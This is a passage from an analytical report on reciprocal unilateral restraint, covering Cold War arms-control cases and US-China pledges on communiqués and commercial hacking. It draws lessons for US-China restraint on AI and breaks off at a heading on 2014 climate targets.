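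Goldstein and Freeman (1991) later described the three governments' behaviour in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine, where routine means that a government tends to go on doing what it did before, whatever the other side does. Routine slows any response to a gesture, so a government that abandons an initiative after a few weeks may do so before the rival's bureaucracy has reacted. They also found that relations within one pair of countries affected the other pairs, but not equally. If China became friendlier to the United States after an American gesture, it may have been reacting partly to Moscow.

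Goldstein and Freeman also simulated how these relationships would respond to different strategies, including tit for tat and several versions of GRIT. The most effective strategy was a progressive version of GRIT, in which the initiating state steadily increased its cooperation. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff (1993), in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, note that another version, which prolonged the unilateral steps, produced more cooperation only for as long as the steps continued. Osgood hoped that reciprocity would eventually sustain itself, but if the simulation is right, a government that repeats the same modest gesture may have to do so indefinitely to maintain the added cooperation.

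Simulations of this kind assume that governments will keep responding as they did in the past. That assumption is questionable for GRIT, which is meant to change how the rival thinks. A rival that recognised a new policy might respond more generously than its record suggests, or might learn to exploit it.

### Did Soviet gestures make a difference?

Schneider and colleagues tested explanations for the end of the Cold War with monthly data from 1948 to 1989. Soviet net cooperation was about 0.24 points higher for each extra point of American net cooperation in the same month. This figure was 0.56 under Truman and 0.46 under Reagan but only 0.03 under Johnson, and the link was not statistically significant under Johnson, Kennedy or Carter. American behaviour in one month also helped to predict Soviet behaviour in the next, but only under Reagan.

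Soviet behaviour became much more cooperative when Gorbachev took office in March 1985. Schneider and colleagues listed 21 Soviet arms control initiatives between 1985 and 1989 that might have belonged to a GRIT strategy, and tested whether Soviet behaviour was different in the months when they occurred. They found no significant effect, whether or not the model included Gorbachev's accession.

This is weaker evidence against GRIT than it looks, because the study measured Soviet cooperation, whereas Osgood predicted a response from the other side, in this case Washington. Schneider and colleagues also suggested that even the Soviet record had not become friendlier because Soviet leaders accused the Reagan administration of inflexibility after the United States rejected some of the initiatives, and accusations count as hostile acts. Osgood warned against mixing conciliation with threats for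 a similar reason.

### Did one side answer the other?

Two governments can become friendlier at the same time without either responding to the other. Soviet net cooperation peaked in November 1985, the month of the Geneva summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. Coders would have recorded the summit as friendly acts by both sides, which could look like reciprocity in a statistical model. An outside shock, such as a war involving their allies, can likewise make both governments more hostile in the same month.

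Monthly totals also do not show the order of events within a month. If Washington made a gesture on the 3rd and Moscow responded on the 20th, the totals would be the same as if Moscow had moved first. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which subjects receive a gesture. The historical record cannot show what Reagan would have done in 1985 without Gorbachev's test moratorium.

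The measurements are rough. Schneider and colleagues compared their data for 1979 to 1989 with another event data set for the same period. The correlation was 0.52 for Soviet behaviour towards the United States and 0.61 for American behaviour towards the Soviet Union, so the two data sets shared only about 27% and 37% of their variation. They also acknowledged that their data take little account of tacit bargaining. For example, a government's quiet decision not to test a weapon gives newspapers no event to report.

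*Detecting reciprocity at global scale* (Frank, Obradovich and colleagues, 2018) later looked for mutual influence between pairs of countries around the world and found reciprocity in many of them. But reciprocity does not necessarily improve relations, since two governments that return every hostile act are also reciprocating. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) examined 12 pairs of states and found reciprocity in nearly all those in sustained conflict, but it did not predict whether a pair would become more cooperative in the long run. States that did become more cooperative had either been reciprocating each other's acts or responding to those of the United States, so some responsiveness seems necessary but not enough.

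### The American and Chinese record

The research that deals most directly with the United States and China is partly theoretical. In *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity*, Goldstein (1995) built a formal model of US–China relations from the results of the three-country study. In the model, a government can move gradually towards cooperation while its rival returns only part of each move. Goldstein found this limited reciprocity "surprisingly effective" at creating the conditions for cooperation, under a range of payoffs and with realistic assumptions about how much governments value the future. If he is right, the United States would not need China to match every step on AI in full. But the model assumes some responsiveness, based on behaviour during the Cold War, when the two countries shared a rival in the Soviet Union for much of the time.

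The more recent working paper *Conditional Reciprocity and Behavioral Synchronization in US-China Trade Wars* studies retaliation, using 37,098 American and Chinese trade actions from 2017 to 2020 and in 2025, when Trump and Xi were both in office. It measures how predictably each government responded in kind and how closely the two matched each other's timing and intensity. Because the leaders were the same in both periods, it is easier to separate the effects of learning from those of personality, although their advisers and economies had changed. Tariffs are unusually easy to reciprocate because each one has a date, a rate and a list of goods. Steps on AI have no such common measure, so leaders who have learned to match tariff increases have not necessarily learned to match restraint on AI.

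Researchers now have far more data than Goldstein and Freeman did. Pang's *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database* contains 1,772,126 events between the two countries from January 1979 to April 2026, drawn from automated news monitoring. Each event has a score from −10 (military assault) to +10 (acceding to demands), according to the database's *Timeline* page. The scale therefore rates giving in to a rival as more cooperative than any bargain between equals, which makes it a poor measure of mutual restraint.

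Most of these events are also talk. The database's *Event Types* page lists consultations, public statements and expressions of intent to cooperate as the most frequent types. A researcher using such data to study AI would find nearly every official remark about human control but miss a laboratory's unannounced decision to hold back a model.

Parallel statements would be especially misleading in event records. A coder would record the September 2026 announcements of the AI Dialogue as two friendly acts in quick succession, one from each side. A statistical model might then count the Chinese announcement as a response to the American one, although officials had negotiated the substance beforehand.

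## What happened when the United States and the Soviet Union tried it?

Between 1958 and 1992, Washington or Moscow unilaterally halted or gave up a weapons activity on six occasions. Sometimes the other government did the same, but Washington refused to in 1985, and after Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, Moscow signed a treaty banning them and secretly built more. When both governments did act, counting events cannot show whether one was responding to the other or the timing was a coincidence. Declassified letters and minutes sometimes can, because they record what each leader knew before he acted.

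### The test moratorium of 1958–61

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was ending its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It added that it might resume if they continued testing. The timing was convenient for Moscow, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to start one.

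President Eisenhower was angry. He went ahead with the American nuclear test series and told the Atomic Energy Commission to enlarge it, since he might want to announce a pause afterwards. But his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought the United States was losing the argument abroad, and that foreign governments would not press Moscow to accept American proposals as long as the United States insisted on testing.

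Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about which country would gain from a halt to testing. The Pentagon expected a military disadvantage, while the president's science adviser, James Killian, thought a pause would preserve the American lead. That summer, Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva to discuss how to detect violations. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), they concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from October 31 if Moscow did the same.

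Both countries hurried to test before the deadline. The Soviet Union conducted 17 tests in September and October, and two more on November 1 and 3. Eisenhower forgave the two late tests, as a generous tit-for-tat player forgives an occasional defection. Neither country then held a full nuclear test for almost three years, although American scientists ran some extremely small experiments that, in CNA's view, broke at least the spirit of the halt.

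A scientific mistake did more harm than the late tests. In January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that, according to new American data, underground tests would be hard to detect below about 20 kilotons, not five. By February Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, was saying that Washington might never have begun treaty talks if it had known this, and that the aim now was to keep Moscow from blaming the United States for failure. Burr and Montford explain that the analysis was wrong because the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union that might be confused with a bomb. Soviet negotiators rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that the Americans took years to find the error.

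The negotiators still came close to a partial agreement in the spring of 1960. On May 1, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the talks stalled. The testing halt had also become less binding. Moscow had promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, and at the end of 1959 Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume after giving notice. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

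On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. Khrushchev's military had pressed him to do so, and preparations had begun well before he announced the tests. Kennedy ordered underground tests within weeks but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

### Kennedy's speech and the Limited Test Ban Treaty

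By early 1963 the dispute over underground tests had come down to how many inspections each country would allow. Washington asked for seven a year, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. According to the declassified history of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), Khrushchev claimed that an American ambassador had privately proposed two or three. Kennedy denied it, but the Soviet side would not raise its limit.

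On June 10, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union. He said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and he announced new talks in Moscow. Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had been exchanging secret messages, so Khrushchev already knew about the talks. He called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt.

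In a 1967 article, *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the following months as a partial test of the theory behind GRIT. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and Moscow stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. Moscow also dropped its objections to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and Washington stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN. Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. On June 20 the two governments agreed to set up the "hot line" between their capitals. In early July, Khrushchev accepted a test ban that left out underground tests, which he had rejected until late spring. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5.

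The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect violations without visiting the other's territory. This removed the inspection dispute that had undermined the earlier moratorium, but left both countries free to keep developing weapons through underground tests. According to a history published by the Hoover Institution, Moscow had long resisted exempting underground tests, partly because it thought the Americans and British would be better at them. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty did a great deal for public health but helped the arms race continue by making underground tests routine.

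Etzioni acknowledged that the early gestures were militarily minor. The United States had recently completed a large series of atmospheric tests and had plenty of data to analyse, and the Soviet Union was relying less on bombers as it built more missiles. Neither country therefore gave up much, which made the gestures weak signals of intent.

Critics of Etzioni's account can also point to other causes. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. Kennedy wanted a test ban to hold back or isolate China, which was developing its own bomb, and his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev also wanted to use the treaty against Beijing. The Soviet quarrel with China was worsening during the test ban talks. The two leaders might have signed the treaty without the speech. But Washington had been proposing a limited ban since 1959, and Kennedy spoke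 eight months after the Cuban crisis. Khrushchev's change of position within weeks of the speech suggests that it at least helped him do something he already had reasons to do.

The exchange slowed in the autumn because, in Etzioni's view, allies (especially West Germany) were objecting more strongly, a presidential election was approaching, and the administration thought public hopes were rising too fast. It did not slow because Moscow had exploited American restraint.

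### Bomb material in 1964

American officials used the term "mutual example" for steps that each government took without a formal agreement. In late 1963 the Soviet Union announced a cut in military spending, and the new American president, Lyndon Johnson, announced an American cut in a speech in January 1964. In the same speech, he said he was cutting production of enriched uranium by 25 per cent and closing four reactors that made plutonium, the other main bomb material. He called on America's adversaries to do the same.

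Johnson then pursued the idea in private. In February he suggested to Khrushchev that the United States might accept inspection of closed plants. The Soviets ignored the suggestion in their reply. When an American official asked about it, Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin said that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, part of the State Department's collection of declassified records. On March 9 Johnson proposed a joint announcement of cutbacks. Khrushchev took so long to answer that American officials became concerned.

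The final arrangements took only a few days. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev agreed to what he called "parallel statements" on April 20. Each leader would mention that he had heard from the other. Khrushchev would not give a figure for uranium, because he wanted to base the Soviet cut on the NATO countries' total production and did not know what France was planning.

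On the agreed day, Johnson said his cuts would reduce American production of plutonium by 20 per cent and of enriched uranium by 40 per cent over four years, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop building two large plutonium reactors and cut uranium production by an unspecified amount. Britain made a similar announcement in more general terms. China complained that Washington had deceived Moscow.

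The two leaders had coordinated their statements well, but the restraint was modest. The Atomic Energy Commission had already recommended the American cutback in February. Burr (2010), in *We can't go on the way we are*, explains that a huge expansion of capacity in the 1950s had put the United States far ahead in bomb material. Moscow rejected American proposals for a verified end to production because they would have made that lead permanent.

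Nobody inspected the Soviet cuts, and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency doubted that Moscow had kept its promise about the two reactors. Washington also put one of its closed reactors under international safeguards, hoping to set an example, but the Soviet Union did not follow. In his June *Statement by the President on the Geneva Disarmament Conference*, Johnson (1964) counted the announcements among "the first steps down the pathway to disarmament". Khrushchev, however, had told Johnson privately that this was not a disarmament measure, although he thought the same method might work for foreign troops in Germany.

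Full halts in the production of bomb material came after the Cold War, again without a treaty. In July 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would no longer make such material. It had already stopped making plutonium in 1988, mainly for environmental reasons. Burr notes that Russia, Britain, France and China announced or began similar halts during the 1990s.

### Biological weapons after 1969

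On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. The pledge was unilateral, because Nixon did not make it conditional on anything the Soviet Union did. His advisers considered biological weapons unreliable in war, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had an interest in discouraging weapons that poorer countries could afford.

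At first, Moscow seemed to respond well. It had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons separately. The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. By then the US Army had destroyed its biological weapons stocks.

The convention did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the early 1970s, around the time it was joining the convention, the Soviet leadership began a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at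 least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were still running a secret programme. If Soviet leaders believed this too, Nixon's pledge failed partly because they could not confirm it. The pledge also gave a hostile government the opportunity to expand its own programme with little risk of discovery, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that prepares weapons. Nixon had nothing to withdraw in response to such an expansion, though he had given up a weapon he did not think the country needed.

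### The Soviet test halt of 1985–87

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined, saying that Moscow had just completed a busy round of tests and that the United States needed to continue testing to keep its weapons reliable and modernise them. Instead, it invited Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada.

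Gorbachev persisted, much as Osgood advised. He extended the halt several times, including after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. In December 1986 Moscow announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on February 3, 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on February 26, ending a halt of almost 19 months.

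American officials could monitor the halt better than they could have in 1958, because seismology had improved. In 1986 Moscow also made the unusual concession of letting a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismic equipment near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This weakened the argument that a ban was impossible to verify. Reagan objected to a ban partly over verification, but also because he wanted to continue testing even if Moscow stopped.

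The administration also distrusted Soviet promises in general. After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Reagan complained in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian) that Moscow had neither corrected nor adequately explained its breaches of earlier agreements. He said he had raised the matter with Gorbachev at two summits.

Gorbachev's halt may still have had some delayed effect. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and in 1990 they agreed on stricter monitoring for two older treaties that limited the size of underground explosions. Gorbachev announced another one-year halt in October 1991. This time Congress responded by passing a moratorium in 1992, against the wishes of the Bush administration. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and many members of Congress saw much less need for new weapons.

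### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The largest exchange began on September 27, 1991, a little over a month after a failed coup against Gorbachev. In a televised address, Bush announced deep cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range weapons meant for use on a battlefield or at sea, and challenged Moscow to take comparable steps. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal". The main announcements were:

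| Date | Leader | Tactical weapons | Long-range weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 27, 1991 | Bush | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,150 in all; remove tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines | Take bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert; cancel mobile missile projects |
| October 5, 1991 | Gorbachev | Destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads; remove tactical weapons from ships and submarines | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert; stop testing for a year |
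| January 28, 1992 | Bush | No major new step | Stop B-2 bomber production at 20 aircraft; cancel a small missile and a new submarine warhead |
| January 29, 1992 | Yeltsin | Confirm Gorbachev's steps; destroy half of the warheads for air-defence missiles, half of the air-launched tactical weapons and a third of the naval ones | Stop producing heavy bombers |

Bush informed Gorbachev before the broadcast but did not wait for him to commit. In a longer study, published by the National Defense University in 2012, Koch emphasises how quickly and secretly a small group of American officials prepared the first set of measures. They took about three weeks, whereas the two governments had spent about nine years, with interruptions, negotiating START, the treaty on long-range weapons they had signed that July.

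Bush had good reasons to make many of these cuts whatever Gorbachev did. Many of the ground-launched weapons in West Germany could reach only East Germany, Poland or Czechoslovakia. By 1991 Germany had reunited and the Warsaw Pact, Moscow's military alliance, had dissolved, so these weapons no longer had useful targets. Ships could carry out their main missions without tactical nuclear weapons. Bush also feared that Moscow might lose control of thousands of small warheads scattered across a disintegrating country, and he wanted to give Gorbachev a reason to collect them quickly.

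By May 1992 Russia had brought the tactical weapons back from the other former Soviet republics, and in July Bush said the United States had completed its withdrawals. Together the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats. Koch notes that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than in any other period.

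Neither country had a right to inspect the other's cuts. Outsiders could see some of the changes, such as the cancellation of a bomber, but not how many warheads remained in a storage site. Yeltsin's fractional cuts were especially hard to check, because nobody abroad can tell whether Russia has destroyed a third of its naval warheads if it never says how many it started with.

In 2004 a senior State Department official, Stephen Rademaker, said that Russia had not fully kept its commitments on tactical nuclear weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that Russia had no obligations, because both countries had made goodwill gestures. In 2020 the State Department again reported that Russia was not keeping all of its commitments. The two governments had never agreed on a list of weapons, a schedule or a procedure for settling complaints, so the United States could do little except repeat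 the accusation.

### What separated success from failure?

Four features of these cases might explain the results:

| Case | Did the initiator want the step anyway? | Could the rival see compliance? | Did leaders use a private channel? | Did a treaty follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Partly; Moscow had just finished a series | In the atmosphere, yes; small underground tests were disputed | They exchanged letters, but mostly relied on formal talks | Not before it collapsed |
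| Kennedy's test halt, 1963 | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes, in eight weeks |
| Bomb material, 1964 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Yes | No | Not known to have mattered | Yes, without inspections |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Partly | Mostly | Letters and summits | No test ban until 1996 |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | Largely | Only in part | Yes | Not for tactical weapons |

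In every case, including the failures, the initiator had some independent reason to act. This helps explain why governments take such steps, since a leader who expects little benefit from a weapon risks little by giving it up. Whether the rival responds seems to depend more on the rival's own interests. Khrushchev had reasons to want a limited test ban in 1963, and Gorbachev wanted to reduce tactical weapons in 1991. But Reagan wanted to go on testing in 1985, and the Soviet leaders of the 1970s wanted biological weapons. Evangelista found the same problem in the disarmament talks of 1955.

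CNA examined the 1958–61 nuclear testing moratorium and two other Cold War cases and found that cooperation depended on whether either side expected a relative advantage, whether leaders were thinking about the long term, and whether cheating would be worth the risk. All three changed during the moratorium. Testing looked more valuable to both governments as the Berlin crisis grew, a test ban treaty seemed less likely, and violations seemed easier to hide.

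Visibility affected whether a response could later be trusted more than whether a rival responded at all. American officials could see that Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing in 1985 and still refused to join him. In both 1964 and 1991, Moscow responded with steps that Washington could not fully check, and American officials later doubted that Moscow had completed them. The contrast is sharpest between two treaties. Under the 1963 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped atmospheric testing, which they could detect from far away. The 1972 biological weapons treaty was at least as binding, but it did not stop a programme that Moscow could hide in laboratories.

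Better visibility can also favour one side. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph it from the air. The United States would have lost little, because Moscow already knew the locations of most American bases. Khrushchev rejected the plan the same evening. He later wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have found that his country was "in a relatively weak position".

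In all three cases where the rival took matching steps and the exchange did not quickly break down, the leaders also used private messages. In 1964 these messages let Khrushchev explain why he could not give a uranium figure, so Johnson did not mistake his vagueness on the day of the announcements for a snub. Khrushchev called the confidential exchange "our dialogue", according to the Office of the Historian. But leaders may also communicate more when they already expect to agree. Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged letters and met twice during the Soviet test halt, yet they did not agree to stop testing.

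A treaty made the 1963 exchange more durable. Kennedy's promise would have lapsed as soon as any other country tested in the atmosphere, as France and China later did, but the treaty still bound Washington and Moscow. Parallel statements can also lead to a treaty. In October 1963 both governments stated that they did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the UN General Assembly welcomed this in a resolution. Kennedy did not want a formal treaty at the time, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but the two countries accepted one in 1967.

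### Did the Soviet collapse make 1991 possible?

Sceptics can argue that the 1991 initiatives were not really reciprocal, because the Soviet state was collapsing and had little choice. On this view, any government in Moscow would have wanted to bring the warheads home, whatever Washington did with its own. Gorbachev had barely survived a coup, needed Western money and could not be sure of keeping control of weapons in the other republics. He replied to Bush in eight days, which was unusually fast for Moscow during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months later.

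This explains much of the speed and scale, but not all of it. Gorbachev had wanted to reduce tactical weapons before the collapse. In May 1989 he announced that he would withdraw 500 tactical warheads from Eastern Europe, and he pressed for negotiations on short-range weapons, which Washington was then reluctant to open. A weak government could also have responded to Bush by keeping more tactical weapons. Some officers had reason to want them as a substitute for shrinking conventional forces, and Russia later did roughly that. Bush's announcement gave Gorbachev an answer to those officers, since he could say that the Americans were giving up the same types of weapons.

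Bringing the warheads home also did not require Moscow to destroy them or to remove tactical weapons from its ships. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Yeltsin confirmed the pledges to take these further steps, and he extended them the day after Bush announced more American cuts. The American initiative probably affected how far Moscow went more than whether it acted.

The 1963 exchange is therefore a better comparison for the United States and China in 2026. Neither government was near collapse then, and each expected to compete with the other for decades. They agreed to stop only the tests that both could detect and that neither badly needed, and they kept testing underground. The 1991 cuts went much deeper, but they covered weapons that were losing their military purpose, whereas Washington and Beijing both expect AI to become more useful.

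## How have American and Chinese pledges fared outside AI?

The United States and China have exchanged pledges since 1972, with mixed results. A promise on commercial hacking, accompanied by a threat of sanctions, held for perhaps two years. The two countries' climate targets, announced together, helped produce a global agreement, which the United States has since left twice. China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, and the United States has promised since 2022 not to blow up satellites in tests, but neither country has persuaded the other to make the same promise.

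### A joint text that recorded disagreement

When President Nixon visited China in February 1972, the two countries had no diplomatic relations, and American forces were fighting a North Vietnamese government that China supplied. The visit nevertheless ended with the *Shanghai Communiqué* (1972), the first joint statement by the two governments.

Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had taken a draft to Beijing the previous October. The Office of the Historian's *American and Chinese Drafts of the Joint Communiqué* collects the versions the two sides exchanged over five days. The American draft followed convention by emphasising common ground and playing down disputes. Premier Zhou Enlai rejected it on Mao's instructions and proposed that each government set out its own views, including those the other found objectionable. Kissinger was surprised, but he later wrote that stating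 differences frankly would reassure America's allies and make any points of agreement more believable.

The final text therefore contains a separate statement from each government within a joint one. In its statement, China declared that the people wanted revolution, and it backed the communist side in Vietnam. The United States supported individual freedom and promised to maintain its ties with South Korea and Japan. The two governments then agreed on a few principles, including that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region.

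The two governments handled Taiwan in the same way. China called Taiwan its province and demanded that American forces leave. The United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the strait "maintain there is but one China", and said it did not challenge that position, but did not say it agreed. It also declared that it would eventually withdraw all its forces from Taiwan, and reduce them as tension in the area fell. Although the document was joint, this conditional promise was made by the United States alone. The last American troops left in 1979.

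The format made agreement possible because neither leader had to endorse the other's words. Nixon could show conservatives at home that he had conceded nothing on principle, and Mao could show the same to revolutionaries abroad. Each government also knew exactly what the other was claiming, because both had approved the whole text.

But the format only postponed the quarrel over Taiwan. When the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1979, the English text again had the United States "acknowledge" the Chinese position, while the Chinese text used a word that usually means "recognise". In a third communiqué in 1982, the United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing regards every large sale since then as a breach. Washington says the promise depended on China's commitment to a peaceful settlement.

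### Commercial hacking, 2015

In the Obama years, American officials accused the Chinese military of hacking American companies and passing their secrets to Chinese competitors. They wanted a rule against stealing for commercial gain, which they said the United States did not do, but they did not want one against stealing for national security. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that one had to "kind of salute" the hackers, widely believed to be working for China, who stole the personnel records of more than 20 million people from a US government agency.

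In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers. In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions on hackers, and in the weeks before Xi's state visit that September, American officials signaled that they were preparing to impose them on Chinese companies.

On September 25, 2015, the two presidents announced an understanding. As in 2026, there was no joint document, but the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) use the same words for the main commitment. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with "the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Both texts also provide for a ministerial dialogue twice a year and a hotline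 for complaints about how either side handled the other's requests for help.

The differences are in presentation. The Chinese list has 49 items, and the hacking pledge is in the 48th, after the purchase of 300 Boeing aircraft and an agreement on film imports. A second, broader pledge appears in the Chinese list and in the White House's *U.S.-China Economic Relations* (2015), again in matching words. It covers misappropriation of trade secrets by any method, including those that don't involve a computer.

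Obama and Xi described the understanding differently at their news conference (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Obama said he had told Xi that the threats to American companies had "to stop". He asked whether actions would follow words, and said sanctions remained available. Xi spoke of a joint fight against cybercrime and warned against politicising the issue. He did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether China would prosecute people who had hacked American businesses. He had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, which gave Beijing an explanation for any later intrusion.

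Nine months later the American security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn* (2016), the best-known attempt to measure the effect. It covers 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. Since early 2013 these groups had broken into networks 262 times, and 182 of the victims were in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word.

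However, FireEye found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. Its analysts attributed the fall to Xi's reorganisation of the military, his campaign against officials who used state resources for private business, public exposure of the hackers, and American pressure. The peak came the month before the indictments, which is consistent with American pressure being a cause. But Xi's reforms were under way at the same time, so the dates can't distinguish their effects.

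The count also has weaknesses. FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks. Its monthly figures covered compromises active at the time, so the total would have fallen if victims expelled intruders faster, even with the same number of break-ins. Thirteen of the groups kept attacking companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the understanding. The pledge prohibits theft for a particular purpose, but a victim can usually see only the break-in. One of the 13 groups, for example, collected files on navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses, from an American technology company. FireEye acknowledged that nobody could classify a theft like this without knowing who used the data afterwards.

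By 2018 American officials believed that China had resumed its attacks. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said in November that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the past year, according to Bloomberg. But he also said that attacks had fallen "dramatically" after 2015, Reuters reported. Because Joyce was accusing China of breaking the agreement, his statement is useful evidence that the agreement coincided with a real drop in attacks.

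On December 20, 2018, the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking for a group called APT10, in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The group had allegedly broken into firms that manage other companies' computer systems, and through them into their clients' networks in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that this violated the 2015 commitment. Secretary of State Pompeo and Homeland Security Secretary Nielsen (2018) said in a joint statement, *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers*, that the campaign had run since "at least 2014". If that is right, some Chinese hackers never stopped, and part of the fall that FireEye measured may have come from hackers switching to methods its analysts were less likely to notice.

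Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying responded that the government had "never in any way participated in or supported" the theft of commercial secrets, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes groundless accusations on cybersecurity issue* (2018). She accused the United States of large-scale cyber espionage against foreign governments and companies. Because Beijing has never admitted to the earlier hacking, it cannot claim credit for reducing it, and the two governments have no agreed baseline for judging a breach.

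It is uncertain why China resumed the practice, if it did. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) raised the possibility that Beijing never meant to give it up and made the promise for diplomatic advantage. Another possibility is that China no longer benefited from keeping the promise. In August 2017 the Trump administration opened an investigation into Chinese technology practices that led to tariffs the following year, so China faced punishment whatever its hackers did. The twice-yearly dialogue also lapsed after three meetings under Obama, and the Trump administration's replacement met only once, in October 2017. Both events happened close to when Chinese behaviour began to deteriorate, according to Joyce.

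The understanding had some influence on other governments. The G20 countries adopted the same rule in November 2015, and China made a parallel commitment with Australia in April 2017. But CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) argued that the rule's ambiguities left cases in which it was hard to establish whether anyone had broken it.

The dispute now extends to AI companies. At a House hearing in June 2026, witnesses described decades of Chinese technology theft (Magnier, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, 2026). In September, China objected to remarks by the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis. According to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), he had called Chinese firms in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets for espionage. The summary in the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after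 economic espionage remarks* (2026) is more cautious, saying he implied that American agencies were spying on Beijing.

In its full Chinese-language statement, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of ignoring its own rules, citing a 2014 presidential directive and a 2022 executive order that forbid American agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies an advantage. It did not mention the 2015 understanding. American officials could answer that finding out what a Chinese laboratory's models can do is ordinary intelligence work as long as nobody passes the results to an American competitor. A Chinese agency that copied an American model for military use could make the same argument. The 2015 wording would permit both, even though the company would suffer the same damage as from commercial theft.

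### Two climate targets, 2014

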